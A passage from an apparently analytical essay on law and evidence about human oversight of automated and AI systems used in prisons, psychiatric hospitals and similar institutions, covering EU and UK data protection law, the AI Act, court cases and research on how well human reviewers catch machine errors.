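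The recommendation is advisory. *Council of Europe Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in Prisons and Probation* (Wahl, 2024) describes its aim as guiding member states' legislation, policy and practice, and a prisoner can't sue a prison for ignoring it. A judge deciding whether surveillance is proportionate could still treat it as evidence of accepted standards, and the Council of Europe cites it in guidance on the right to private life. It doesn't apply to psychiatric hospitals. Prisons may have few other standards to follow, since the draft commentary reported that most European jurisdictions did not yet use such technology in prisons and that almost none had rules about it.

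### Article 22 and its counterpart for prisons

The binding rules come mainly from the EU's data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automated decision to lock a patient in a bedroom would surely qualify. An alert that sends a nurse to the door probably would not, because the nurse decides what to do on arrival.

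Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions that allow an organisation to automate the decision: the person expressly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or EU or national law authorises it. The first two are of little use to an institution that holds people against their will. According to the Council of Europe's draft commentary, consent can't normally justify processing prisoners' data, because the prison has so much more power than the prisoner. Involuntary patients are hardly in a better position to refuse. That leaves legislation, which must include suitable safeguards.

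Even where an exception applies, Article 22 forbids automated decisions based on health data unless the patient explicitly consents or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest, and it requires safeguards in either case. A system that predicts a patient's behaviour from clinical notes plainly uses health data, and a bedroom camera that measures breathing might too. A psychiatric hospital that wanted software to lock doors by itself would therefore need a fairly specific law permitting this, and a general power to run a hospital would probably not be enough.

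Prisons mostly fall under a separate law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive. It applies to authorities that prevent or prosecute crime or carry out criminal penalties, and to other bodies that national law entrusts with those powers, which would include a company running a prison. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect him or her, unless EU or national law authorises them. Consent or a contract is not enough, and the authorising law must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention.

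On paper, then, a prisoner has slightly more protection than a bank customer. But the right to obtain human intervention does not guarantee that a person decides first. A parliament could authorise software to confine prisoners to their cells and let them ask an officer to review the decision afterwards. The directive requires "appropriate safeguards", and a court might find that later review is not appropriate for a measure that lasts an hour, but the text does not settle this.

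The purpose of the processing decides which law applies, so one institution may have to follow both. When a prison processes data for tasks unrelated to crime or punishment, such as paying its staff, it must follow the GDPR. The GDPR also covers civil psychiatric hospitals and state care homes. It usually covers immigration detention as well, since that isn't a criminal penalty. Secure hospitals that hold patients on the orders of a criminal court are harder to classify. Which law applies to them may depend on whether national law treats the detention as carrying out a penalty.

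The directive also bears on whether the technology has to work. It requires authorities to keep personal data accurate for the purposes they use it for, and to be able to show that they have. Jeffrey Ewert relied on a similar Canadian statute when he challenged his risk scores, and a European prisoner could try the same argument about a score from an unvalidated tool. The reference to purpose would help, because a prison uses the score to judge what the prisoner might do, not to record the tool's output.

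### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act regulates the design and sale of AI systems as well as their use. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current text, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

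- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

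A hospital would fail the last two requirements if its staff could neither open doors that its software had locked nor shut the software down. Because of the phrase "safe state", designers would also have to consider whether each door should be locked or unlocked after a nurse stops the software, a question they might otherwise overlook. The safer choice depends on whether the emergency is an assault or a fire.

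Article 14 generally lets a high-risk system act by itself as long as somebody can understand it, overrule it and stop it. Nobody has to approve individual outputs, except in remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face on a camera feed. There, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law may waive this check for law enforcement where requiring two people would be disproportionate. Article 14 thus comes close to treating human control as a means of keeping the technology working and safe, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from automated decisions even if the software is right.

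Prisons can fall under the Act. Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the Act's definition of a law enforcement authority, which includes public authorities that carry out criminal penalties. The European Commission's page of examples, *Law Enforcement*, classes as high-risk a tool that a prison uses to predict reoffending from criminal records, violence inside the prison or socio-economic data. The tool remains high-risk even if an officer makes the final decision. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat human involvement as a duty that comes with high-risk status, not as a way of avoiding it.

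The Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling someone or assessing their personality. The Commission considers the prison tool lawful because a conviction, or the suspicion on which someone is detained, is a verifiable fact that links the person to a crime. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves people in prison less protected against prediction than people outside, so prisoners have to rely on the quality of the tool and its overseers.

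According to the Commission's page, the law enforcement category excludes systems that detect unusual movements, such as running, raised arms or a fighting stance, without identifying anyone. That covers many prison cameras. The exclusion makes sense for a camera that alerts an officer. But because the example doesn't consider what the camera is connected to, a camera that locked a corridor whenever it detected a fight might also fall outside Article 14, unless it was high-risk for another reason. Article 14 would then not require a stop button for the doors, though it would require the supplier of a risk score that an officer reads at a desk to provide one.

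Prison call-monitoring software could count as high-risk if it evaluates individual prisoners. The Commission treats as high-risk a system that analyses people's online posts and flags them for possible extremist links. Software that scored prisoners on what they said in phone calls seems similar. Software that only transcribed the calls would not evaluate anyone, so it might not be high-risk.

The list of high-risk uses has no separate entry for psychiatric hospitals, but some technology used in them may still be high-risk. Statewatch's *Annex I*, an extract from the Act, includes emotion recognition under biometrics, and a camera that inferred anger from a patient's face would probably count. A camera that measures pulse and breathing may well be a medical device, and AI in such regulated products can be high-risk under separate provisions. An ordinary motion sensor on a ward is likely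 to be neither an emotion recognition system nor a medical device.

None of these duties applies yet. The Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect a few days earlier postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include law enforcement (National Law Review), and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until then, people in European institutions must rely mainly on data protection and human rights law.

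### Reviews that change nothing

Data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an institution could try to avoid the restriction by having an officer sign whatever the software recommended and calling the result a human decision. The law would offer little protection if a signature were enough to exempt a decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law, made the tactic harder in its 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise nobody would have been answerable under Article 22, since the lender did not calculate the score and the agency did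 not refuse the loan. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq explains that describing a system as an aid to human decision-making is not enough.

In prisons, this reasoning would cover many tools that institutions describe as advisory. If a European prison gave the same assurance as South Korea's, that AI would not "solely" determine a prisoner's treatment, it would also have to show that its officers did not simply adopt the score. How strongly officers draw on the score is a question of fact. How often they depart from it is useful but incomplete evidence, because they may agree with a good tool for good reasons. The judgment concerned the GDPR, while most prison risk scores fall under the Law Enforcement Directive, but the two rules are worded very similarly, so a court would probably interpret them similarly.

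A year earlier, in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court had considered what a useful review involves. The case concerned an EU scheme in which police units screen air passenger records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Software compares the records with databases and preset criteria, and an officer must individually review every match before the unit passes it on. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 at least five out of six people the software flagged turned out on review to be false matches. It treated the reviews as essential and required states to give officers clear and precise rules and objective criteria for them, partly to prevent discrimination. States also had to keep records so that others could check that the process was lawful. If the officer's result differed from the software's, the authorities were to prefer the officer's where appropriate.

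The Court also ruled out machine learning that could change the screening criteria without human intervention or review. It added that a passenger might have no effective way to challenge a result if nobody could work out why the program had flagged them. The Court was interpreting one piece of legislation, which required the criteria to be fixed in advance, so its judgment does not ban self-adjusting software from prisons. But a prisoner whose risk score rises for reasons that no officer can discover may similarly have no effective way to challenge it.

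This kind of passenger screening suits human review unusually well because a false match produces a name on a list, which an officer has time to examine before anything happens. But the officer never sees the passengers the software wrongly ignored, just as an officer who reviews a suicide sensor's alerts never sees the attempts it missed.

Reviewers also need the power to change the result. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the taxi company Uber €824.99 million for breaching Article 22. According to Mondaq, the company's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and permanently deactivated accounts over poor customer ratings. The authority said that any human review had to be effective and able to change the outcome, and it found that Uber's was not. The decision is not final because Uber has appealed, arguing that the fine is too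 severe and that it had already changed the practices.

Losing a telephone account affects a prisoner differently from how losing an income affects a driver, but both need the same thing from a reviewer. A commentary in the National Law Review, evidently on the same decision, suggests asking whether the reviewer has enough information, authority and ability to depart from the system's recommendation. An officer on a night shift may have the authority in theory but see only a red flag on a screen. The size of the fine is a poor guide to what a prison would face, because the Dutch authority based it on Uber's worldwide turnover, which a state prison does not have, and the GDPR lets each country decide whether its public bodies can be fined at all.

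European human rights law takes a similar view of nominal supervision. In a 2021 case about secret surveillance in Slovakia, the European Court of Human Rights considered judges who endorsed the security services' actions without genuinely checking the facts. According to the Council of Europe, such supervision is incompatible with the right to private life. The case did not involve prisons or AI, but if a judge's approval is inadequate when given without checking the facts, a duty officer's is unlikely to be enough for equally intrusive technology used in a prison.

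### Britain's safeguards and the duty to inquire

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed the rule on automated decisions. Under the version in force since 5 February 2026, a public body can make most of these decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, provided it follows the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data, are still more tightly restricted, so a psychiatric hospital has less freedom to automate decisions than a benefits office.

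British prisons process much of their data under separate rules for law enforcement. The same reform added comparable safeguards to those rules. Authorities may withhold these safeguards for reasons such as public security, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A prison could invoke this exemption more easily than most public bodies. If it did, the prisoner might spend a night in isolation before anyone had considered his case, and the prison might still have complied with data protection law.

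Article 22C stops applying once a person is meaningfully involved. Samiul Huq (not the Huq who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) that officials then fall under another duty in English law, to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need for a decision. This duty comes from *Tameside*, a 1976 case in which the government had ordered a newly elected local council to go ahead with a plan to abolish its grammar schools. The minister thought the council could not select pupils for those schools in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held the order unlawful, partly because the minister had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers.

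Samiul Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on AI needs information about the system as well as the person. A governor who kept a prisoner in a high-security wing because of a risk score would have to ask whether the tool was suitable for that purpose and how reliable it was. How far he had to inquire would depend on the statute and on how heavily he relied on the score. The argument is attractive because it applies to exactly the decisions that Article 22C does not cover, and it does not require proof of discrimination. The *Bridges* judgment on facial recognition also required an authority to investigate its software, but under a statutory equality duty.

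But the duty to inquire is modest. Courts mostly let the authority decide how much to investigate. They intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. A governor who had read the supplier's validation report might pass this test even if an independent study would have been much better. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether such a lenient standard is adequate for AI and has suggested closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because when an official relies heavily on a system, its reliability becomes central to whether the decision is rational. His view would require less change in the law, but it gives a prisoner less certainty about what a judge will ask for.

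The English approach has one advantage for prisoners over the American one. The Court of Appeal has said that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that the authority has the relevant information. American courts treat a warden's wide discretion as a reason not to interfere. An English prisoner could argue that because the governor had wide discretion, the governor should have found out whether the software worked. No English court seems to have applied *Tameside* to a prison's AI tool in this way.

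### Decisions that Germany and Finland leave to software

Some European countries have used their freedom to authorise fully automated decisions. Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative decision entirely by machine if a law permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. The authority must also consider relevant facts that a person reports and that the automated procedure would miss.

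German tax law, for example, allows a tax office to assess a return without an official looking at it, unless there is a reason for one to do so. A taxpayer can supply such a reason by writing in a free-text field provided for the purpose. Taxpayers therefore have some control over whether a human considers their case. Few proposals for institutions include anything similar, although it would partly answer the objection that human control of machines gives power to the staff and none to the residents. A prisoner could be entitled to send a charge to an officer by writing a sentence about what happened.

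Under a 2023 amendment to Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may automate a decision if nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. People must write the software's rules on the basis of the law, which in practice excludes systems that learn their own rules from data. The authority must disclose that the decision was automated, and a person who receives an unfavourable decision must generally be able to ask the authority to reconsider it free of charge.

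These laws show that European legal systems don't always require a human decision. But they don't help an institution that wants software to restrain people, because decisions about restraint nearly always involve discretion. Somebody has to judge how dangerous the situation is and whether something milder would do. A prediction that a patient is 70% likely to become violent supplies only one of the facts for that judgment and doesn't remove the discretion.

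A similar rule for prisons would also divide decisions between machines and officers in a slightly odd way. A machine could calculate a release date alone, because working it out from the length of a sentence and the time already served involves little or no discretion, though a mistake might keep someone in prison for months. Choosing which of two ordinary cells a prisoner sleeps in would need an officer, because it involves some discretion. Discretion is a good test of whether human judgement can contribute, but it doesn't measure how much harm an error can do. A prison that automated release dates would therefore need a quick way for prisoners to challenge the calculation.

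### South Africa's grant checks

South Africa used an automated system that rejected people by applying a simple rule to incomplete information. In 2020 the government introduced a Social Relief of Distress grant for people with no income. It later accepted only online applications and automatically checked applicants' income against bank accounts and government databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022, while the government estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group. He attributes the fall to the new application process, though the figures alone don't show how many people who lost the grant were entitled to it.

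One criterion was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit, so the system could treat a temporary loan, or money held for a relative, as income. An official who asked about the deposit might have quickly learned what it was. Applicants could appeal only online, and in many cases the regulations made the automated decision final.

In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and to social security. The case gives some support to Brobst's view that technology has to work for the people it is used on, because even checks that processed every bank statement correctly might have wrongly identified who was destitute.

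The ruling gives less support to a right to a human decision. Gaffley takes it to mean that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring. The government might have met much of the criticism by changing its definition of income and accepting applications and appeals on paper. The applicants were also not in custody, although many of them, like people in custody, could not go elsewhere for help. The ruling could still be overturned, because the government appealed and the case was awaiting its hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal on 24 August 2026.

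## How much human control is enough, and does it catch errors?

Brobst asks for "sufficient" human control without explaining how much is sufficient, and most laws that require oversight are no more exact. Human control consists of several powers, and an institution can give its staff one while withholding the others, so counting the people involved doesn't show how much control they have.

### Who holds which powers

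People have six ways to control an alarm that monitors prison cells or hospital bedrooms for signs of self-harm. Institutions usually divide these powers roughly as follows.

| Power | What it involves | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the purpose | Deciding that the alarm is for saving lives and not for discipline | Managers, within the law |
| Choosing thresholds | Deciding how suspicious a movement must be to raise an alert | The supplier by default, or managers if the contract lets them |
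| Reviewing single outputs | Watching the video or going to the room | Officers and nurses |
| Overriding | Cancelling an alert, or acting without one | Officers and nurses, sometimes with a manager's approval |
| Stopping the system | Switching it off and going back to regular rounds | Managers and the supplier |
| Hearing appeals | Reconsidering a decision after a complaint | Managers or an outside body |

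Officers and nurses have the most visible powers, but managers and suppliers decide how useful those powers are. If the alarm's threshold is high, it raises few alerts and the officer may never learn of the cases it missed, while a low threshold may produce more alerts than he can look into. A nurse is often better informed than an officer when reviewing an alert, because she may know that a particular patient always rocks in his sleep, but she may have no say in whether the ward keeps the alarm. The supplier can have more power than the contract suggests, since an update may change the threshold without anyone on the ward noticing.

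The prison service in England and Wales has assigned some of these powers explicitly. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022) describes its policy of using an algorithm to recommend a prisoner's initial security category. Staff review the recommendation and can change it, and the governor appoints a manager to be responsible for ensuring that the tool works properly. Separating the two jobs makes sense, because someone who sees one case at a time can't easily tell whether a tool is wrong too often. But the manager can't control the tool without access to its results and the power to suspend it.

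Eiger and colleagues point out that prison technology companies answer to the officials who sign the contracts, not to the prisoners and families who use the products. Officials can get into far more trouble over a missed threat than over a prisoner woken by a false alert, so a company that wants to keep its contract has some reason to set the alert threshold low and leave the officer on duty to deal with the false alerts.

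### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can catch a mistake only if he is able to discover it and do something about it. When a prison's monitoring system flags possible self-harm, an officer who sees only the alert has nothing to check it against. If he can also watch the video, read the notes and visit the cell, he may find that the prisoner is exercising. To interpret what he finds, he has to know the signs of self-harm and the mistakes the alarm usually makes.

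Staff need authority as much as knowledge. An officer who has to wake a manager before lifting a restriction will probably leave it in place until morning. But formal authority isn't enough if staff are reluctant to use it. Immigration officers in New York could override a program that recommended detention, but they hardly ever did, according to the detainees' lawyers.

Fear of blame can make staff reluctant to cancel alerts. If a nurse cancels an alert and the patient is later hurt, the record will show her decision, but if she follows a false alert and staff restrain the patient needlessly, she can say that she followed the procedure. To make it safe for nurses to disagree with an alert, the hospital has to investigate needless restraint as seriously as missed emergencies, and it must not punish a nurse for a reasonable judgment that turns out badly.

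The reviewer also needs time. If an officer receives 120 alerts in an eight-hour shift, he has four minutes for each, provided he does nothing else. If rounds, meals, telephone calls and reports take up half the shift, he has two minutes.

Four minutes may be enough to watch a short video, but not to walk to a cell, talk to the prisoner and write a note. If each visit takes ten minutes, he can respond in person to only 48 of the 120 alerts in a shift. The work is also discouraging if only 15% of alerts are real, as in the earlier example of a system that monitors 1,000 residents, because 102 of the 120 will be false.

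The average hides delays as well, because alerts don't arrive at regular intervals. Suppose they arrive at random and each takes exactly three minutes to deal with. The officer is then busy for three-quarters of the shift, which sounds manageable. But the standard formula for the average wait in such a queue is

*ρt* / (2(1 − *ρ*)),

where *t* is the time each alert takes and *ρ* is the share of the officer's time that alerts fill. With *t* at three minutes and *ρ* at 0.75, an alert waits four and a half minutes on average before the officer opens it, which could be too long for someone who is attempting suicide. If each alert takes the full four minutes, *ρ* is 1 and the formula has no finite answer, because the backlog tends to keep growing.

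The prison can hire a second officer or raise the alarm's threshold. If the higher threshold cuts the number of alerts to 60, the officer has eight minutes for each, but the alarm will miss more real cases. A manager should make that choice openly and write it down, so that it isn't left to an officer rushing through the alerts.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners worried about autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" for control that is more than nominal. They feared, among other things, that such weapons would cause harm for which nobody was responsible. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to make the idea precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from "guidance control", a concept in the philosophy of free will. It holds roughly that people are responsible for an action when it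 comes from their own way of making decisions and that way of deciding responds to reasons. From this they proposed two conditions that any autonomous system must meet.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that what the system does be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

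A self-harm alarm can fail either condition. The hospital's reason for having it is to keep patients alive without disturbing or humiliating them more than necessary. An alarm that reacts only to sudden movement doesn't track that reason, because sudden movement is a poor sign of danger. The alarm fails the tracing condition if nobody involved both understands it and accepts responsibility for it. This would be the case if the supplier's engineers know its limits but have never seen a ward, the manager bought it based on a brochure, and the nurse has learned only how to silence it.

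Neither condition requires anyone to approve each alert. A well-tested alarm could meet both while running unattended for hours. Both could go unmet even if an officer clicks through 120 alerts a shift. The account therefore helps distinguish real from apparent control, but it includes no figure for how responsive an alarm must be. It also refers to the reasons of the people who design and deploy the system. Those reasons may well include concern for patients, but patients have no guaranteed say in what the system tracks.

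### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Most oversight laws are based on the assumption that a competent official who looks at a machine's output will notice when it is wrong. To examine that assumption, Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions based solely on automated processing, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He compared these policies with research on how people use automated systems and concluded that the vast majority of that research shows people to be unreliable overseers.

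One reason human overseers miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a nurse fails to notice a patient in trouble because the alarm did not sound. In a commission error, she acts on a false alert although she could have seen that it was false. Green cites research in which London police checked matches from live facial recognition and judged them correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. The EU's AI Act will require suppliers to help overseers stay aware of the bias, which is sensible but may not achieve much.

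Explaining a system's output does not reliably help people catch its errors. In some of the experiments that Green describes, explanations led people to trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. He also cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. One is that an institution buys a system because it does a job better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its work.

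People can also trust a machine too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than people. According to the paper, researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and aversion in forecasting. If the pattern holds in prisons, officers may believe an alarm that a prisoner is harming himself but disregard a score that predicts he will be violent next month. The paper adds that time pressure and complicated tasks seem to increase reliance on the machine, which is another reason to worry about the officer with 120 alerts.

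Green's conclusion is somewhat broader than his evidence. Some of the experiments used laypeople in place of officials. He also faults American judges for often overriding risk tools to detain people the tools would have released, but nobody can know what a detained person would have done if free. Even so, the research gives legislators little reason to assume that review works merely because a competent person does it. Green's criticism of the *Loomis* ruling, which let judges consider a risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence, is also hard to answer. A score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so it serves no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any.

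### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence for human review comes from a computer fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, according to the predicted risk that a child will be taken into care or that somebody will report the family again. If the risk of being taken into care scored 18 or higher, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

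The county later discovered that database errors, such as queries that wrongly returned zero, had distorted some of the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and examined what the screeners had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including the period before the county began using the tool.

The screeners caught many of the scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent nearly 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and only about 30% of the rest. They did less well with scores that were too high. They sent for investigation 66% of all the reports that the tool marked as needing it, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Below the highest range of scores, they seem not to have noticed inflated scores.

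The screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high, which may put a prisoner on a stricter wing. Review would therefore protect prisoners better from a tool that overlooks a danger to them than from one that exaggerates the danger they pose.

A "wrong" score in this study was one that differed from what the tool should have displayed. A correctly displayed score could still be wrong about a family, and the comparison doesn't show whether screeners would notice. Some independent evidence does support their judgment. When social workers visited the families whose displayed scores of 11 to 15 were too low, they opened a case for more than half, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

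De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners did so well. The screeners had time to read the original records, which still showed the correct information. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they were free to disagree with it. The researchers couldn't vary these conditions, so this explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the advantage may fade as experienced staff leave. A prison could try to preserve it by having officers assess some prisoners without seeing the score.

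Hotline screeners could also notice when the tool had missed something, because a person answered every call, including those with low scores. An officer who responds to a self-harm alarm has no chance to notice what the alarm missed unless someone keeps making rounds or checks a sample of recordings that raised no alert.

### Corrections that get lost

In Catalonia, the law requires a risk assessment before anyone's final release from prison. The authorities use a tool called RisCanvi, but staff can overrule its scores. In support of this arrangement, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites research by Portela and colleagues, which found that such assessments are most accurate when they follow a structured method but leave trained professionals free to overrule the model. This conflicts with the older studies, in which probation officers'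 overrides made predictions worse. The results may differ because a structured method makes it harder to override a score on a hunch.

How often staff override RisCanvi does not show whether their review works. If they changed 2% of scores, the tool might nearly always be right, or staff might rarely check the scores. Telling which would require following up the changed scores and a sample of the unchanged ones. Even then, nobody could observe whether a prisoner who stayed in prison would have reoffended if released.

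*Model Multiplicity* also mentions reports of several cases in which staff lowered a prisoner's high score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors cited the original score when opposing his release. The staff had the information, competence and authority to correct the machine's score, but their correction had little effect because the original score stayed in the file, where someone with a different aim could use it.

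Something similar happened at a school in Maryland. A school is not a place of confinement, but this is an unusually well-documented case of people reviewing an automated alert. Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for firearms. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had a bag of crisps and was waiting outside Kenwood High School after football practice.

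The company's staff looked at the image first. They thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school district, according to a spokesperson quoted by the local news site The Banner. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 two of the district's safety officials and a police representative had reviewed it and cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first police arrived at 7:23. They handcuffed Allen at gunpoint and searched him.

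One group of reviewers approved a false alert, and a second group corrected it within two minutes. Police came anyway, because the software had also notified people who were not supposed to act on it. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that 15 people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. According to The Banner's account of the inspector's report, the principal opened the alert on a phone, enlarged the picture, and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds. The inspector thought zooming in could make a user overlook the cancellation message.

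It is also unclear whether the principal was trained. The district told the inspector that it had trained administrators in person but had no attendance records to prove it. The inspector recommended holding training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using the company's app instead of text messages.

Four students sued in November 2026. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* summarises their complaint, which alleges that the software gave the alert a 90% confidence rating and that the principal sent the officer a screenshot more than ten minutes after the cancellation. No court has ruled on these claims. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the principal had overridden the cancellation, but according to the inspector, she hadn't seen it. Either way, the district's procedure allowed a cancelled alert to bring armed police. Omnilert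 told the station that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That is right, but at Kenwood, keeping the alert cancelled depended on all 15 people reading a second message.

Too many alerts are very unlikely to be the explanation. The students' lawyer claims that the county, whose schools have more than 7,000 cameras, gets 12 false positives a day, so the district's safety staff had plenty of time for each alert. The overall false-positive rate is less clear. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the complaint cites the inspector for a rate above 99%. The Banner describes the inspector's report as saying that fewer than 1% of alerts required staff to notify the police, which is a different measure. The software would be right to raise an alert about a realistic toy gun, even though staff might not need to notify the police.

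The case also shows that extra reviewers can make a system worse, depending on how it combines their decisions. Suppose each reviewer mistakes a false alert for a real one 5% of the time. If a single designated reviewer decides, the police respond to 5% of false alerts. If any one of 15 reviewers can call the police, they respond to about 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵). If two reviewers have to agree, the police respond to only 0.25%, but the system also misses more real guns. If each reviewer wrongly dismisses 5% of real guns, two who must agree will miss nearly 10%. These figures assume that reviewers err independently, which is unrealistic when they all look at the same picture, so the true differences would be smaller.

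Charles County, also in Maryland, sends alerts from the same software only to its security team. Its director of school safety told The Banner that the district had no false positives. This is one official's account of his own programme in a smaller district, so it can't prove that the arrangement is safer. But limiting the recipients reduces the number of people who can act on an alert after someone has cancelled it. A prison could also have the software withdraw the original image or score as soon as an authorised reviewer changes it, keeping a copy only for auditors.

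### When a reviewer makes the result worse

Human review can add mistakes as well as remove them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people and AI working together performed worse than whichever of them did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A standard deviation measures how widely results vary, and by convention a difference of about 0.2 is small. Working together improved the result when people were better than the AI and worsened it when the AI was better.

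Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first study. The results were similar. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

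Neither analysis is about prisons. The newer one excludes simple predictive models, which are probably closer to most prison risk scores, and its results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any single task. AI agents did nearly all of its searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with the better of the two is a little harsh, because choosing whichever scored higher in each experiment favours lucky results. Still, two largely separate bodies of research reached similar results, and the problem persists with newer AI.

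Vaccaro and colleagues recently found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output. This seems to contradict Green on one point, but both findings could be true. If an explanation makes people follow the AI more readily, and the AI is usually right, their average performance will rise even if they get no better at noticing its errors. An institution that relies on staff to catch errors should therefore test that ability directly rather than infer it from better average performance.

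A simple calculation explains why review tends to hurt once a machine becomes good. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *d* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*d*.

Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10% wrong. A reviewer who corrects half the errors and spoils 5% of the correct decisions will remove 50 errors and add 45, reducing the total from 100 to 95. If the supplier then halves the error rate to 5%, the same reviewer will remove 25 errors and add about 48, raising the total from 50 to about 73. At that error rate, a reviewer reduces errors only if they are more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to spoil a right one.

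Brobst's standard requires technology to work and humans to control it to ensure that it does, but these requirements can conflict. If a hospital's door-locking software makes fewer mistakes without a nurse's review, the hospital must choose between having the fewest mistakes and having a nurse decide each case.

If human control matters only as a means, the hospital can drop the nurse's review and keep the powers that do improve accuracy, such as setting thresholds and auditing results. If it is a separate condition of lawfulness, meeting it means accepting some loss of accuracy. That position is defensible, but patients bear the consequences, and anyone who holds it should be willing to say how many extra mistakes would be too many. In the example, there are about 23 more per 1,000 decisions.

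Mistakes also differ in seriousness, which a simple count doesn't reflect. Review might add 30 unnecessary visits to bedrooms and prevent five wrongful restraints. Most patients would probably prefer that, even though the total number of errors would rise. An institution therefore has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is before it can say whether review makes the system better or worse.

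### Better reviews, and control over the whole system

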